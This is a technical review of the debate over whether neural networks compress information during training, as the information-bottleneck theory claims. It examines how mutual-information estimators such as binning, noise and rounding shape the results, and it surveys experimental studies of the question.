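With a small weight, the tanh activations occupy only a few intervals near zero. At w = 1 they spread almost evenly over all 30, and the information is close to its maximum of log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. As the weight grows further, nearly all activations move to the two ends, and the information in T falls toward 1 bit, the sign of the input. For ReLU, the negative half of the inputs always gives zero, while the positive half spreads over more intervals as the weight grows. Each doubling of a large weight doubles the number of intervals the positive half covers, which adds about half a bit.

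A tanh network that starts with small weights moves down this table as it learns. While its weights are small, it can compute only a nearly linear function, so they must grow for it to learn a nonlinear rule. Saxe and colleagues confirmed that the activations in the last three layers of their tanh network ended up in the top and bottom intervals. In this account, the weight growth that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had observed produces the compression.

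The neuron still carries the information, because tanh never quite reaches 1 and a sufficiently precise decoder could recover X at any weight. Saxe and colleagues showed how much the measurement depends on the intervals. When they spaced the intervals evenly in wX rather than in tanh(wX), which makes them very narrow near −1 and 1, the information measured for the single neuron kept rising with the weight, and most layers of the full tanh network no longer compressed. When they binned at the full precision of the computer's numbers, roughly 2³² values per neuron, most layers stayed at the full 12 bits throughout training. Only the last and smallest tanh layers lost information, near the end of training, when some activations became too similar for the computer to distinguish.

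The coarse bins may still measure a real property of the features. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) identify the binned quantity as a measure of how tightly the activations cluster.

### Generalization with and without compression

Saxe and colleagues also studied linear networks, whose neurons pass on a weighted sum without an activation function. If one assumes Gaussian noise of variance σ² in a layer's activations, I(X;T) has an exact formula and no binning is necessary. For normally distributed inputs with variance 1, it is

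I(X;T) = ½ log₂ det(I + WWᵀ/σ²)

W is the matrix that maps the input to the layer, det is the determinant and the I inside it is the identity matrix. Saxe and colleagues omit the factor ½, but this omission does not affect whether the information rises or falls. For one neuron with weight w, the formula reduces to ½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²). The noise exists only in the calculation, as with the kernel method.

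A linear "teacher" network with random weights generated the labels, with some noise added, and a "student" network learned to predict them. One student hardly overfitted, while another, in a setting chosen to encourage overfitting, did so substantially. I(X;T) did not fall in either. To get the opposite combination, Saxe and colleagues trained tanh networks on 30% of the patterns from the 2017 task. These compressed substantially and still overfitted modestly. The experiments therefore cover every combination:

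| | Generalized well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | tanh, original setting | tanh, 30% of the patterns |
| No compression | ReLU; linear student | linear student |

The tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns add little, since the 2017 runs with 5% had also compressed and overfitted. The networks that generalized without compression are stronger evidence against the theory, because they contradict its claim that compression is the reason for generalization. But this evidence depends on whether the measurement that found no compression was accurate.

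A small example gives a reason to doubt the claim regardless of the measurements. In a linear network with one hidden neuron, a first weight of 1 and a second weight of 10, the hidden neuron holds ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits about the input when σ² = 1. Swapping the two weights raises this to ½ log₂ 101 ≈ 3.3 bits. Both networks multiply their input by 10 and make identical predictions on all data, so I(X;T) measured this way cannot by itself determine how well a network generalizes.

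### Training without gradient noise

To test the diffusion argument, Saxe and colleagues trained tanh and ReLU networks with stochastic gradient descent and with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the entire training set. The tanh networks compressed about as strongly with full-batch as with stochastic gradient descent, and the ReLU networks did not compress with either method.

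This test contradicts the claim that gradient noise causes compression, at least for the network that inspired the claim. Noise may still contribute to compression in other networks, such as large ones that train for a long time after reaching a low error.

Saxe and colleagues also found the change from drift to diffusion in the gradients of tanh, ReLU and linear networks, whether or not the network compressed. A linear model with one hidden neuron may explain why the change is so common. Its weights start out too small, so at first nearly every example pushes them upward. Near the minimum of the loss, the average gradient is close to zero, but individual examples still push the weights in different directions. Any training run that gets close to a minimum should therefore show the change.

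Saxe and colleagues found no compression in the hidden layers of a ReLU network trained on MNIST, although its gradients went through the same change. This result weakens the 2017 inference that the change in gradients implied compression on MNIST.

### Forgetting only the irrelevant inputs

If some inputs are pure noise, a network that generalizes well has to ignore them, which seems to require compression. Saxe and colleagues tested this with a linear student that had 100 inputs, only 30 of which affected the teacher's labels.

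The layer's total information about the input did not fall during training. Its information about the 30 relevant inputs rose strongly, while its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell. This decrease happened while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, not in a separate later phase.

A single neuron with one relevant input R and one irrelevant input N shows how the total can rise while one part falls. Let the neuron compute aR + bN, with both inputs of variance 1 and assumed noise of variance 1. Then

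I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + a² + b²)

I(N;T) = ½ log₂((1 + a² + b²) / (1 + a²))

Suppose training changes the weights from a = 1, b = 1 to a = 3, b = 0.5. The total information rises from 0.79 to 1.68 bits, while the information about N falls from 0.29 to 0.02 bits. Even if b had stayed at 1, the information about N would have dropped to 0.07 bits, because the larger relevant signal makes the irrelevant one harder to recover.

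This result supports part of the original intuition, since the network does discard irrelevant detail, as compression was supposed to do. But the information plane shows only the total information the features keep about the input, so this benefit may not appear there at all. The linear network's features also became more useful without becoming more minimal.

### The dispute over estimation

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded to these findings in the paper's public review. According to Noshad, Zeng and Hero's *Scalable Mutual Information Estimation using Dependence Graphs* (2018), the two argued that Saxe and colleagues had missed compression because they estimated mutual information poorly. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports that the objection was about the binning of the ReLU activations.

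Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) describe a weakness of that binning in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*. Saxe and colleagues used one set of intervals for all layers and epochs, but the largest activations can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. If the largest activation in the run is 100, each of the 100 intervals is 1 wide. When a layer's activations are all below 1, they fall into a single interval and the layer appears to hold no information. As the activations grow, they spread over more intervals and the measured information rises, which could hide compression.

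Noshad and colleagues used a different estimator on the MNIST network that Saxe and colleagues had studied. The estimator rounds the activations to a grid, assigns the grid cells to a limited number of buckets, and counts how often inputs and activations fall into the same pairs of buckets. It combines the results from several grid sizes so that their errors largely cancel. Averaged over 20 training runs, all hidden layers showed some compression with both tanh and ReLU, though the amounts differed. Noshad and colleagues also point out that the kernel method gives only upper and lower bounds on the mutual information, and that the upper bound was sometimes twice the lower.

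Their result weakens the claim that ReLU networks do not compress, but does not clearly overturn it. They trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, whereas Saxe and colleagues used ordinary stochastic gradient descent, so the estimator was not the only difference. The proof that their estimator is accurate also assumes that the mutual information is finite, but it is generally infinite in a deterministic network with continuous inputs. A measured fall in mutual information therefore still depends on how coarsely the estimator rounds.

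Chelombiev and colleagues reused the 2017 task but set the interval boundaries separately for each layer and epoch, so that every interval contained the same number of distinct activation values. As a check, they adapted the kernel method too, by scaling its noise to the layer's largest activation. They trained 50 networks for each activation function, also with Adam.

With ReLU, the outcome depended on the random initial weights. Some networks compressed first and then fitted, others only fitted, and in others the hidden layers hardly moved. On average, I(X;T) was roughly flat. Tanh gave the strongest compression, but ELU, Swish and centered softplus, which do not saturate on both sides, also compressed on average. A measured fall in I(X;T) therefore does not require two-sided saturation, though such saturation makes a fall more likely.

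The intervals that Chelombiev and colleagues used also remove much of the saturation effect in the one-neuron model. If each interval must hold the same number of distinct values, 30 intervals give about 4.9 bits however large the weight, until rounding makes different activations equal. The falls they measured probably come largely from neurons in the same layer becoming more alike, which cannot happen in a model with one neuron.

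They also tested whether compression correlates with generalization. For each layer, they measured how far I(X;T) had fallen from its peak by the end of training, as a fraction of the peak. A layer that peaks at 10 bits and ends at 8 would score 0.2. They then averaged the layers' scores to get a score for the network. The score for the hidden layers had no significant correlation with accuracy. Accuracy correlated significantly only with compression in the output layer, which has to sort inputs by class for the network to be accurate.

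The results with L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared weights, fit the original theory better. The penalty made ReLU networks compress late in training, and their test accuracy kept improving instead of declining through overfitting. Chelombiev and colleagues suggest that compression may be a way to avoid overfitting. But the penalty also restricts how complicated a function the network can learn, so it could reduce both overfitting and I(X;T) without one causing the other.

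The variation between runs also limits what experiments on such small networks can establish. The hidden layers had 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons, so a few unlucky initial weights could change a whole layer. Chelombiev and colleagues mention this small size as a possible reason for the variation. A single small network can refute a claim about all networks, such as the claim that compression needs gradient noise, but how often small networks compress is a poor guide to how often large ones do.

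In the 2019 version of their paper, Saxe and colleagues replied that greater accuracy alone could not settle the disagreement, because there is no finite true value for a better estimator to approach. They argued that the paths on the information plane largely reflect the assumptions that make the numbers finite. Shwartz-Ziv did not accept this conclusion and still maintained the original account in a 2021 thesis.

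*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) notes that an estimator's settings still often dominate its results, and proposes a measure that needs no arbitrary bins. It uses instead the regions into which a ReLU network divides the input space according to which neurons are active. The measure gives the information that an input's region holds about the label, so it cannot show whether I(X;T) falls. It also becomes uninformative when nearly every example has its own region, because it then approaches the full label entropy even if the network has learned nothing.

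### A larger model with a formula for information

In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018) designed networks whose information they could calculate rather than estimate from samples. Each constrained weight matrix is a product USV, where U and V are fixed random rotations and training changes only the diagonal matrix S, which stretches or shrinks individual directions. For very wide networks of this kind, a formula from statistical physics gives the entropy of each layer. Gabrié and colleagues proved the formula for a two-layer case with random weights and checked it against exact results for linear networks during training. They had to assume a little noise in the activations (variance 0.00001) to keep the information finite.

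In layers of 1,000 neurons with random, untrained weights, the formula reproduced the pattern from the one-neuron model. As the weights grew, entropy rose and then fell in a layer with hardtanh, a version of tanh made of straight lines, but only rose in a ReLU layer. In trained linear networks, I(X;T) kept rising without harming generalization, as Saxe and colleagues had found.

By contrast, when Gabrié and colleagues trained two nonlinear classifiers, I(X;T) fell in all hidden layers for most of training, after a short initial rise in some of them. One classifier used ReLU and the other hardtanh, each alternating with linear layers. Each input was 500 numbers generated from a hidden code of 100 numbers. The label was the sign of the first number in the code, so the other 99 were irrelevant. Test accuracy reached 99.1% with ReLU and 99.6% with hardtanh.

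The ReLU result is stronger evidence than the results from adaptive estimators, because coarse bins or too few samples cannot explain it. A ReLU network can therefore compress under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, at least with this restriction on its weights and this assumption about noise. The task may also matter, because 99% of the code was irrelevant here, compared with 70% of the inputs in the linear experiment where the total information did not fall. No experiment has separated the effect of the task from that of the activation function and the restricted weights.

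Gabrié and colleagues did not find the link between compression and generalization that the 2017 theory predicts. In the hardtanh network, two layers showed no compression in an initial stage, yet performance on new data improved along with performance on the training data during that stage. Compression was also not stronger in deeper layers, although Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported that the deeper layers kept the least information about the input.

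## What estimates of information measure, and a review of twenty studies

As Saxe and colleagues argued, a more accurate estimator cannot settle the disagreement over compression. In a deterministic network, one that adds no noise, the true value of I(X;T) is usually either infinite or constant during training.

### Why the true value is infinite or constant

In a deterministic network, I(X;T) is the entropy of T. If T can vary continuously, that entropy is infinite. For example, if T is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, rounding it to two equal intervals gives 1 bit, four intervals give 2 bits, and 1,024 intervals give 10 bits. Each halving of the interval width adds a bit, and specifying T exactly would take infinitely many halvings.

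Amjad and Geiger proved that I(X;T) is infinite in every layer for almost every choice of weights in networks with many common activation functions. Their theorem requires at least part of the input's probability to be spread continuously over a region rather than concentrated on separate points. The activation function must either be smooth with a positive slope everywhere, like tanh, or change distances only by bounded factors, like leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero.

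The proof uses a dimension that measures how fast entropy grows as rounding gets finer. If the features have dimension d, each halving of the interval width adds about d bits. An input of N numbers has dimension N. For almost all weights, a later layer's dimension equals the width of the narrowest layer so far, counting the input, and the activation function doesn't change it. Every layer has at least one neuron, so the dimension is at least 1 and the entropy grows without limit. Even a layer with two neurons therefore holds infinite information about an input with hundreds of continuous values.

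The theorem does not cover ReLU because ReLU sends all negative inputs to zero. With some weights, a ReLU network's features take only a few distinct values, and I(X;T) is finite. Amjad and Geiger give an example in which I(X;T) jumps between a few finite values as one parameter changes, and is infinite for some settings in between.

Digital images are discrete, since each pixel has a limited number of levels, but researchers rarely know the probabilities of all possible images. They usually treat the n examples in a dataset as the only possible inputs, all equally likely, so H(X) = log₂ n. Since different examples nearly always have different activations, I(X;T) is also log₂ n, which is about 13.3 bits for the 10,000 test images of MNIST. It changes only if two examples start or stop having exactly the same activations.

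The label information is also fixed, at I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). In such a network, neither the fitting phase nor the compression phase can reflect a change in the true mutual information. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy conclude that there is strictly nothing to estimate, because the value is known before training begins.

### What binning and added noise measure

Estimators return finite, changing numbers because they make the features less precise. Binning rounds feature values into intervals and measures how much information the rounded features hold about the input, so the estimate depends on the width of the intervals.

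Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, illustrates the effect with 512 points from four equally common classes, drawn as the features of a layer with two neurons. The measured values depend on how the bins compare with the spacing of the points:

| Bins compared with the points | Measured I(X;T) | Measured I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Wider than the gaps between classes | about 0 | about 0 |
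| One bin for each class | 2 | 2 |
| Several bins for each class | about 4 | 2 |
| Nearly every point in its own bin | about 9 | 2 |

The estimate is close to zero bits when the bins are so wide that almost all points share one, and it rises to log₂ 512 = 9 bits when they are narrow enough for each of the 512 points to have its own. If a network multiplies all its features by 0.1, the estimate changes as if the bins were ten times wider, even though no two points have merged.

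The last row also shows why measured label information can mislead. A bin that holds a single example determines that example's label, so I(T;Y) reaches 2 bits even if the classes are thoroughly mixed. The plot then shows no fitting phase, however much the network learns. Geiger found this pattern in the convolutional layers of image classifiers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image and produce very many activations. On the dataset, these layers appeared to keep all the information about the input throughout training.

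Goldfeld and colleagues varied the bin width for the 2017 network. With bins 0.0001 wide, the estimate for every hidden layer stayed near 12 bits for almost all of training, while wider bins gave very different curves. But as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note, the estimate for the last hidden layer fell toward the end of training at every width shown. The measured amount of compression therefore depends on bin width, but the fall in that layer reflects a real change in how its features are arranged.

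Kernel density estimates, and estimates that add Gaussian noise to the features, use a noise width instead of a bin width. Suppose two equally likely inputs have features a distance d apart, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Without noise, the features always distinguish the inputs, so they carry 1 bit of information about the input. With noise, they carry about 0.16 bits when d = σ, 0.91 bits when d = 4σ, and almost exactly 1 bit when d = 10σ. With many points in equally common classes, the estimate is close to H(Y) if the noise blurs together the points within each class but not the different classes, and close to zero if it blurs all the points together.

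If a network itself adds noise during training and use, I(X;T) can be finite and describe the information that later layers actually receive.

### Too few examples

Rounding makes the information finite, but a limited sample can still be too small to measure it accurately. An estimate based on counting how often each pattern of rounded activations occurs among N examples cannot exceed log₂ N bits, because N examples can produce at most N different patterns.

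In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) tested the method on simulated vectors of independent random bits, whose true entropy they knew. With 1,000 examples, the estimates began to fall short at about seven or eight bits per vector and leveled off near log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, the highest estimate possible with that many examples. The true entropy of 20 fair bits is 20 bits, about twice that limit.

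For layers whose neurons output only 0 or 1, Nothnagel and Geiger recommend at most about seven neurons with 800 examples and ten with 10,000. Raj and colleagues had earlier measured such layers with 20 neurons, which have about a million possible output patterns, using at most 60,000 images by Nothnagel and Geiger's count. Their estimates could look constant because they had reached their maximum. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby avoided this problem in 2017 by counting every possible input, so their values are exact for the rounded features.

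### Why the measured values can rise between layers

Measured values of information can violate the data processing inequality. Suppose four inputs, one from each class, have activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in one layer, and the next layer multiplies them by 10. With bins 0.5 wide, all four activations fall into the same bin in the first layer but into separate bins in the next. Measured information about both the input and the label rises from 0 to 2 bits, although the true value is 2 bits in both layers.

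The inequality still holds, but it applies to a chain in which each step uses only the result of the previous one. The rounded activations don't form such a chain because the second layer computes its output from the exact activations. The network can therefore still use distinctions that rounding removed from the measurement.

The layers' measured positions on the information plane therefore need not move left from one layer to the next, although Tishby and Zaslavsky's theory requires the true values to do so. A low measured I(T;Y) in an early layer also doesn't mean that the network has permanently lost the label information, because a later layer may spread the same features out until the classes fall into different bins.

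### Geometric compression

Geometric compression means that features shrink or form tighter clusters, whether or not any information is lost. Some kinds of bins detect it and others don't. Suppose a single neuron's activations for one class are spread evenly over an interval 2 wide, while those for all classes together span 10. Later in training, the class covers an interval 4 wide and all classes together span 40. With fixed bins 0.5 wide, the class goes from four bins to eight, a rise of 1 bit. With bins one-tenth as wide as the total range, it goes from two bins to one, a fall of 1 bit. Both results are correct, because the class has grown in absolute size but shrunk relative to the total range.

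Basirat, Geiger and Roth (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective on Information Plane Analysis*, used both kinds of bins to study training on MNIST. They gave their networks a layer with two neurons so they could plot its features and compare the plot with the estimates. With an L2 penalty on the weights, the area the features covered shrank from about 47 × 69 to 7 × 7, and the fixed-bin measurement fell. At a bin width of 0.5, the smaller area contains about 14 × 14 = 196 bins, which limits the measurement to about 7.6 bits wherever the points lie within it.

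Without the penalty, the area grew from about 45 × 36 to 88 × 116, and the information plane showed expansion in two of the three runs. Accuracy was nearly the same with the penalty (96.6%) as without it (96.4%). In a convolutional network, the features expanded under fixed bins both with and without the penalty. The direction of movement along the horizontal axis was thus largely unrelated to accuracy, though most networks do well on MNIST.

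Low information and tight clusters are also different things when the network's own noise makes I(X;T) finite. Consider one feature whose values within a class have variance s² before the network adds noise of variance σ². If both are normally distributed, the within-class information is

I(X;T|Y) = ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

With s² = σ² = 1, this is 0.5 bits. If both variances fall to 0.01, the class becomes ten times narrower but the information is still 0.5 bits. If instead s² stays at 1 and σ² rises to 100, the class becomes about seven times wider and the information falls to 0.007 bits. A change in cluster width alone therefore doesn't show whether information has been lost.

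Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, use a similar model to explain results from about 500 trained networks with built-in noise. They measured the scatter within each class relative to the distances between class centers. Overall, networks with less information about the input had more scattered classes, contrary to what one might expect. The rank correlation between information and scatter on the training data was −0.75 in networks trained with an explicit penalty on within-class information, and −0.46 in networks that multiplied their activations by random noise.

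These correlations do not show that information makes clusters tighter. The strongest information penalties also produced networks that did not fit their task well, and such networks have scattered classes. In the networks with multiplicative noise, the correlation changed sign between training settings, from −0.54 in one to 0.27 and 0.37 in two others. Adilova and colleagues suspect that differences in generalization affect both quantities. They also warn that information estimates for high-dimensional features depend strongly on the estimator. Still, the results are good evidence that neither kind of compression can substitute for the other.

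### The twenty studies

Geiger's review, first posted in 2020 and published in a journal in 2022, covers twenty works that tracked estimates of I(X;T) and I(T;Y) while classifiers trained. It leaves out networks that reconstruct their input and networks trained with an information penalty. Geiger included unpublished papers because the field was moving quickly. The 2017 paper by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had not passed peer review but had more than 700 citations at the time.

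The review groups the findings on compression as follows.

- Six works observed it: Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, Noshad and colleagues, Raj and colleagues, Darlow and Storkey, Jónsson and colleagues, and Kirsch and colleagues.
- Nine had mixed results: Saxe and colleagues, Chelombiev and colleagues, Gabrié and colleagues, Goldfeld and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, Elad and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, Schiemer and Ye, and Wickstrøm and colleagues.
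- Five did not observe it: Abrol and Tanner, Balda and colleagues, Nguyen and Choi, Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi, and Yu and colleagues.

Geiger also recorded whether each work claimed that compression causes good generalization:

| Compression | Supported a causal link | Made both kinds of claim | Denied a causal link | Made no claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Mixed | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
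| Not observed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 20 |

We cannot infer from these numbers what proportion of neural networks compress. The works used at least eight kinds of estimator, and Geiger argues that results from different estimators are not directly comparable. The networks studied are also not a representative sample, since sixteen of the twenty works used MNIST, the 2017 task or both. Several works were designed to test the original claims, and so used cases where those claims might fail.

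A survey can still show whether the result varies with the method. Eight of the works used binning, and all eight found compression in at least some cases. The five that found none used other methods. If those five had been distributed at random among the twenty, the chance that none of them used binning would be about 5%. This fits Geiger's explanation that the estimator strongly influences the result, but the works also differed in their networks and training methods. Changing only the estimator on a single network, as Goldfeld and colleagues did in their bin-width experiment, gives stronger evidence.

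Geiger concludes that the compression in these plots is often geometric, and that one can often rule out a fall in the true I(X;T). Studies with opposite findings can therefore both be right, because fixed bins and adaptive bins measure different properties of the same features.

Geiger finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalization more convincing than the evidence for one. Six works deny the link, two endorse it and eleven take no position, so the count alone is not a good reason to agree. A better reason is that some networks, such as the ReLU network of Saxe and colleagues, generalized well without measured compression. However, many of these counterexamples rely on the same kinds of estimates as the original claim. They show that a network can generalize without geometric compression at the scale of the chosen bins or noise, but the network might have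 compressed at another scale.

Geiger's last conclusion, that features do not need to be minimal, depends less on the estimators. Amjad and Geiger's theorem extends the argument from invertible networks to ordinary tanh networks. When inputs are continuous, a tanh network's features hold infinite information about the input, so they are never minimal for a task with a finite number of classes. Many of these networks generalize well anyway, so strict minimality cannot be necessary for good performance, although deliberately discarding information might still improve it.

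Geiger does not recommend abandoning the information plane. Its plots can still describe how features spread out, shrink or cluster during training, provided that the reader knows which estimator produced them. These changes may be more closely related than mutual information to how well features separate the classes. As Amjad and Geiger point out, a simple decision rule works well when each class forms a tight cluster far from the others. But a fall in measured I(X;T) does not establish that such clusters have formed. If all features shrink by the same factor, I(X;T) measured with fixed bins falls, while the classes remain exactly as separable as before.

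## Experiments in networks whose information is finite

In an ordinary deterministic network, the true I(X;T) usually cannot fall during training, so a measured fall is hard to interpret. Several groups therefore made I(X;T) finite and dependent on the weights by changing the network rather than the measurement. Some added random noise to the activations, so that a layer cannot pass on infinitely fine detail. Others allowed each neuron only a limited number of values.

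### Gaussian noise in every hidden layer

Goldfeld and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to the output of every hidden neuron. The network trains with this noise, and each layer receives the noisy outputs of the layer before. The quantity they measure therefore satisfies the data processing inequality, unlike binned values.

To check whether noisy networks resemble ordinary ones, researchers trained convolutional networks on MNIST with different amounts of noise. Without noise, the networks misclassified 50 of the 10,000 validation images on average. They misclassified 51 with σ = 0.1, 86 with σ = 0.2, and about 2,200 with σ = 0.5. A little noise barely reduced accuracy, and the features stayed similar to those of the noiseless network.

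A single tanh neuron shows how information falls in this setting. It has four equally likely inputs, of which −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 belongs to the other. The noise has σ = 0.01. Training gives the neuron a bias of about −2.3 times its weight, which puts the steep part of the tanh curve between the classes. For three sizes of the weight, the noise-free activations and the resulting information are:

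| Weight | Activations for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | Groups the noise leaves distinct | I(X;T) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.92, −0.76, −0.37, 0.21 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −1.00, −1.00, −0.86, 0.60 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00, 0.97 | 2 | 0.8 |

At a weight of zero, all four inputs have the same activation and I(X;T) is zero. The information rises as the activations move apart, then falls in two steps as the three inputs of the first class merge near −1. The final 0.8 bits equals the entropy of the label, so the neuron ends with a minimal sufficient representation. With much more noise, the three inputs are never distinguishable, so the information only rises, although the activations cluster as before.

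Goldfeld and colleagues found the same connection in a noisy version of the 2017 tanh network, with σ = 0.005. In the fifth hidden layer, which has three neurons, I(X;T) rose until the features began to cluster around epoch 80. It then fell as saturation pushed the features into opposite corners of the cube of possible values. Each cluster contained mostly inputs of the same class. Compression therefore occurs on this task even when I(X;T) is finite and the estimator has a proven error bound, so it is not just a product of binning.

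They then added a penalty that pulls each weight matrix toward an orthonormal one, which keeps the weights from growing. Most neurons no longer saturated, no tight clusters formed, and the compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations. Test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. The compressing network's test loss also began to rise around epoch 3,200, while the penalized network's did not. The comparison shows that a network can do well on this task without compression, but it does not show that compression is harmful, because the penalty may itself have prevented overfitting.

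Some networks compressed without saturation. A noisy linear network did so because its narrowing layers projected the inputs into clusters, though its accuracy was only 89%. A small leaky ReLU network compressed when its weights moved inputs of one class onto the negative side, where the slope is one-tenth as steep and the activations lie closer together. The ordinary ReLU version of the 2017 network barely compressed, because some of its features clustered at zero while others spread out along the positive axis, and the two effects roughly canceled.

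The method's limit is the width of a layer. To estimate I(X;T), Goldfeld and colleagues run inputs through the network many times and place a Gaussian bell curve of the known width σ on each noise-free activation vector. For a layer of d tanh neurons and n samples, the average error is at most

(8cᵈ + d log(1 + 1/σ²)) / (4√n)

where c is a constant. Each additional neuron multiplies the first term by c, and it takes c² times as many samples to cancel the increase. Even for the small 2017 network, the formula required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error within a tenth of the plotted range. They used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the result. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that the exponential growth is not a flaw of this particular estimator, because every good estimator for the problem has it.

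### Dropout as the source of noise

Few practical networks add Gaussian noise to their activations, but many use dropout, which multiplies activations by random factors during training. The factor is usually 0 or 1, so each neuron is switched off with some probability. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, proved that I(X;T) is still infinite under this form of dropout when the inputs are continuous. Every neuron stays on with some probability, and the network then behaves like a deterministic one, whose features hold infinite information. This makes the average over all dropout patterns infinite too.

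They also proved that factors drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian with mean 1, do make the information finite. The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the activations meet some mild conditions. ReLU networks meet those conditions if the probability density of the inputs is bounded.

Multiplicative noise, unlike additive noise, scales with the activations. If all activations in a layer shrink by a factor of ten, the noise does too, so I(X;T) does not change. A fall in I(X;T) under dropout with multiplicative noise therefore cannot come from uniform shrinking, which is one of the changes that fixed bins register as compression.

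Adilova and colleagues measured one layer near the output in each of three networks with Gaussian dropout. Two were MNIST classifiers, a convolutional network with 99% accuracy and a fully connected one with 97%. The third was ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, to which they added a layer of 128 neurons before the output. It reached 94% on CIFAR-10. They found clear compression in all three networks with the new estimate, but none with binning.

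They suggest that the disagreement may arise because the compression is not geometric or because binning had too few examples. The second explanation is probably at least partly right. In a convolutional MNIST network without additive noise, Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron, and the binned information still stayed at about log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits in every layer throughout training. In layers this wide, even two bins per neuron give nearly every image its own cell, so binning cannot detect compression.

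Another experiment used information dropout, which learns how much noise to add for each input and penalizes I(X;T) in the loss. With a weak penalty, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 compressed. A version with a quarter as many filters did not, and its I(X;T) rose throughout training to about the larger network's final level. With the strongest penalty there was almost no compression, probably because too little information entered the layer, and test error was 5% higher. Whether a network compresses can depend on how much information it takes in early in training, even if its final I(X;T) is about the same.

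These layers are the widest in this group of experiments, but the evidence from them is the least certain. Adilova and colleagues checked their estimator on simulated data and describe the network results as preliminary. Their estimates of I(X;T) were often orders of magnitude larger than those of I(T;Y). If the estimates are roughly right, the features remained far from minimal even after compression, which Adilova and colleagues say makes a link with generalization questionable.

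### Rounding inside the network

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided noise by rounding activations while the network runs. In their 8-bit networks, each activation takes one of 2⁸ = 256 values, evenly spaced between the layer's lowest and highest activation, and the next layer receives only the rounded value. This differs from binning, where the experimenter rounds a copy of the activations and the network continues to use the exact ones. In the rounded networks, T has finitely many values, and I(X;T) equals the entropy of T, which one can compute by counting how often each pattern of values occurs.

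They trained 50 tanh and 50 ReLU networks of this kind on the 2017 task. In the tanh networks, I(X;T) stayed close to its maximum of 12 bits in most hidden layers. Only the last hidden layer compressed, and its fitting phase was also interrupted by a small compression phase. In the ReLU networks, no hidden layer showed a compression phase, and I(X;T) in the last one rose slightly after about 1,800 epochs. The output layer compressed with both activation functions. Saxe and colleagues had reported the same contrast between tanh and ReLU hidden layers from binned values, and on this task it does not depend on measurement error.

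However, the results depend on the number of bits. With 32 bits per activation, almost no information was lost between layers. With 4 bits, more layers of the tanh network moved visibly in the plots, which looked much like those from 2017. The 4-bit networks were also slightly less accurate, and Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that binning discards information the network needs. The comparison with the 2017 plots is only suggestive, because 4 bits allow 16 values per neuron, while Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 bins.

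For MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues used a ReLU network with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons. Averaged over 20 runs, the hidden layers compressed slightly around epoch 1,500, but having only two neurons to represent ten digits limited accuracy to about 90%. A network with four layers of ten neurons and a small convolutional network both had accuracy near or above 95%. In these more accurate networks, I(X;T) stayed at or near its maximum in every hidden layer, so counting showed no clear compression.

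### How many examples counting requires

Lorenzen and colleagues call their values exact, which is correct for the 2017 task because they counted all 4,096 possible inputs. For MNIST, the values are exact only if the images in the dataset are treated as all the possible inputs. The dataset is only a sample of handwritten digits in general, so the entropy of the rounded features for that larger population has to be estimated.

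Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, analyze how well this works. Suppose T has k possible patterns, and n examples are available. The obvious method, known as the plug-in estimate, treats the observed frequency of each pattern as its true probability. On average this gives too low an entropy, because rare patterns are missing from the sample. When n is large, the shortfall is about

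(k − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

if all k patterns can occur. Wu and Yang show that the plug-in estimate is as accurate as any method, up to a constant factor, only if n is at least of the order of k²/(log k)².

A layer of d neurons that output only 0 or 1 has k = 2ᵈ patterns, so k doubles with each neuron and the required sample nearly quadruples. The table applies the rule, with logarithms to base 2, and gives the shortfall for a layer in which all patterns are equally likely:

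| Binary neurons | Patterns k | k²/(log₂ k)² | Shortfall with 800 examples | Shortfall with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 334 | 0.12 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10,500 | 1.0 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2.7 billion | over 10 bits | over 6 bits |

These figures explain the limits that Nothnagel and Geiger recommend, which are seven neurons for 800 examples and about ten for 10,000. An eighth neuron would require 1,024 examples, more than the 800 available in the first case. The limits are approximate because the rule gives only the order of magnitude, but the shortfalls show that they are sensible.

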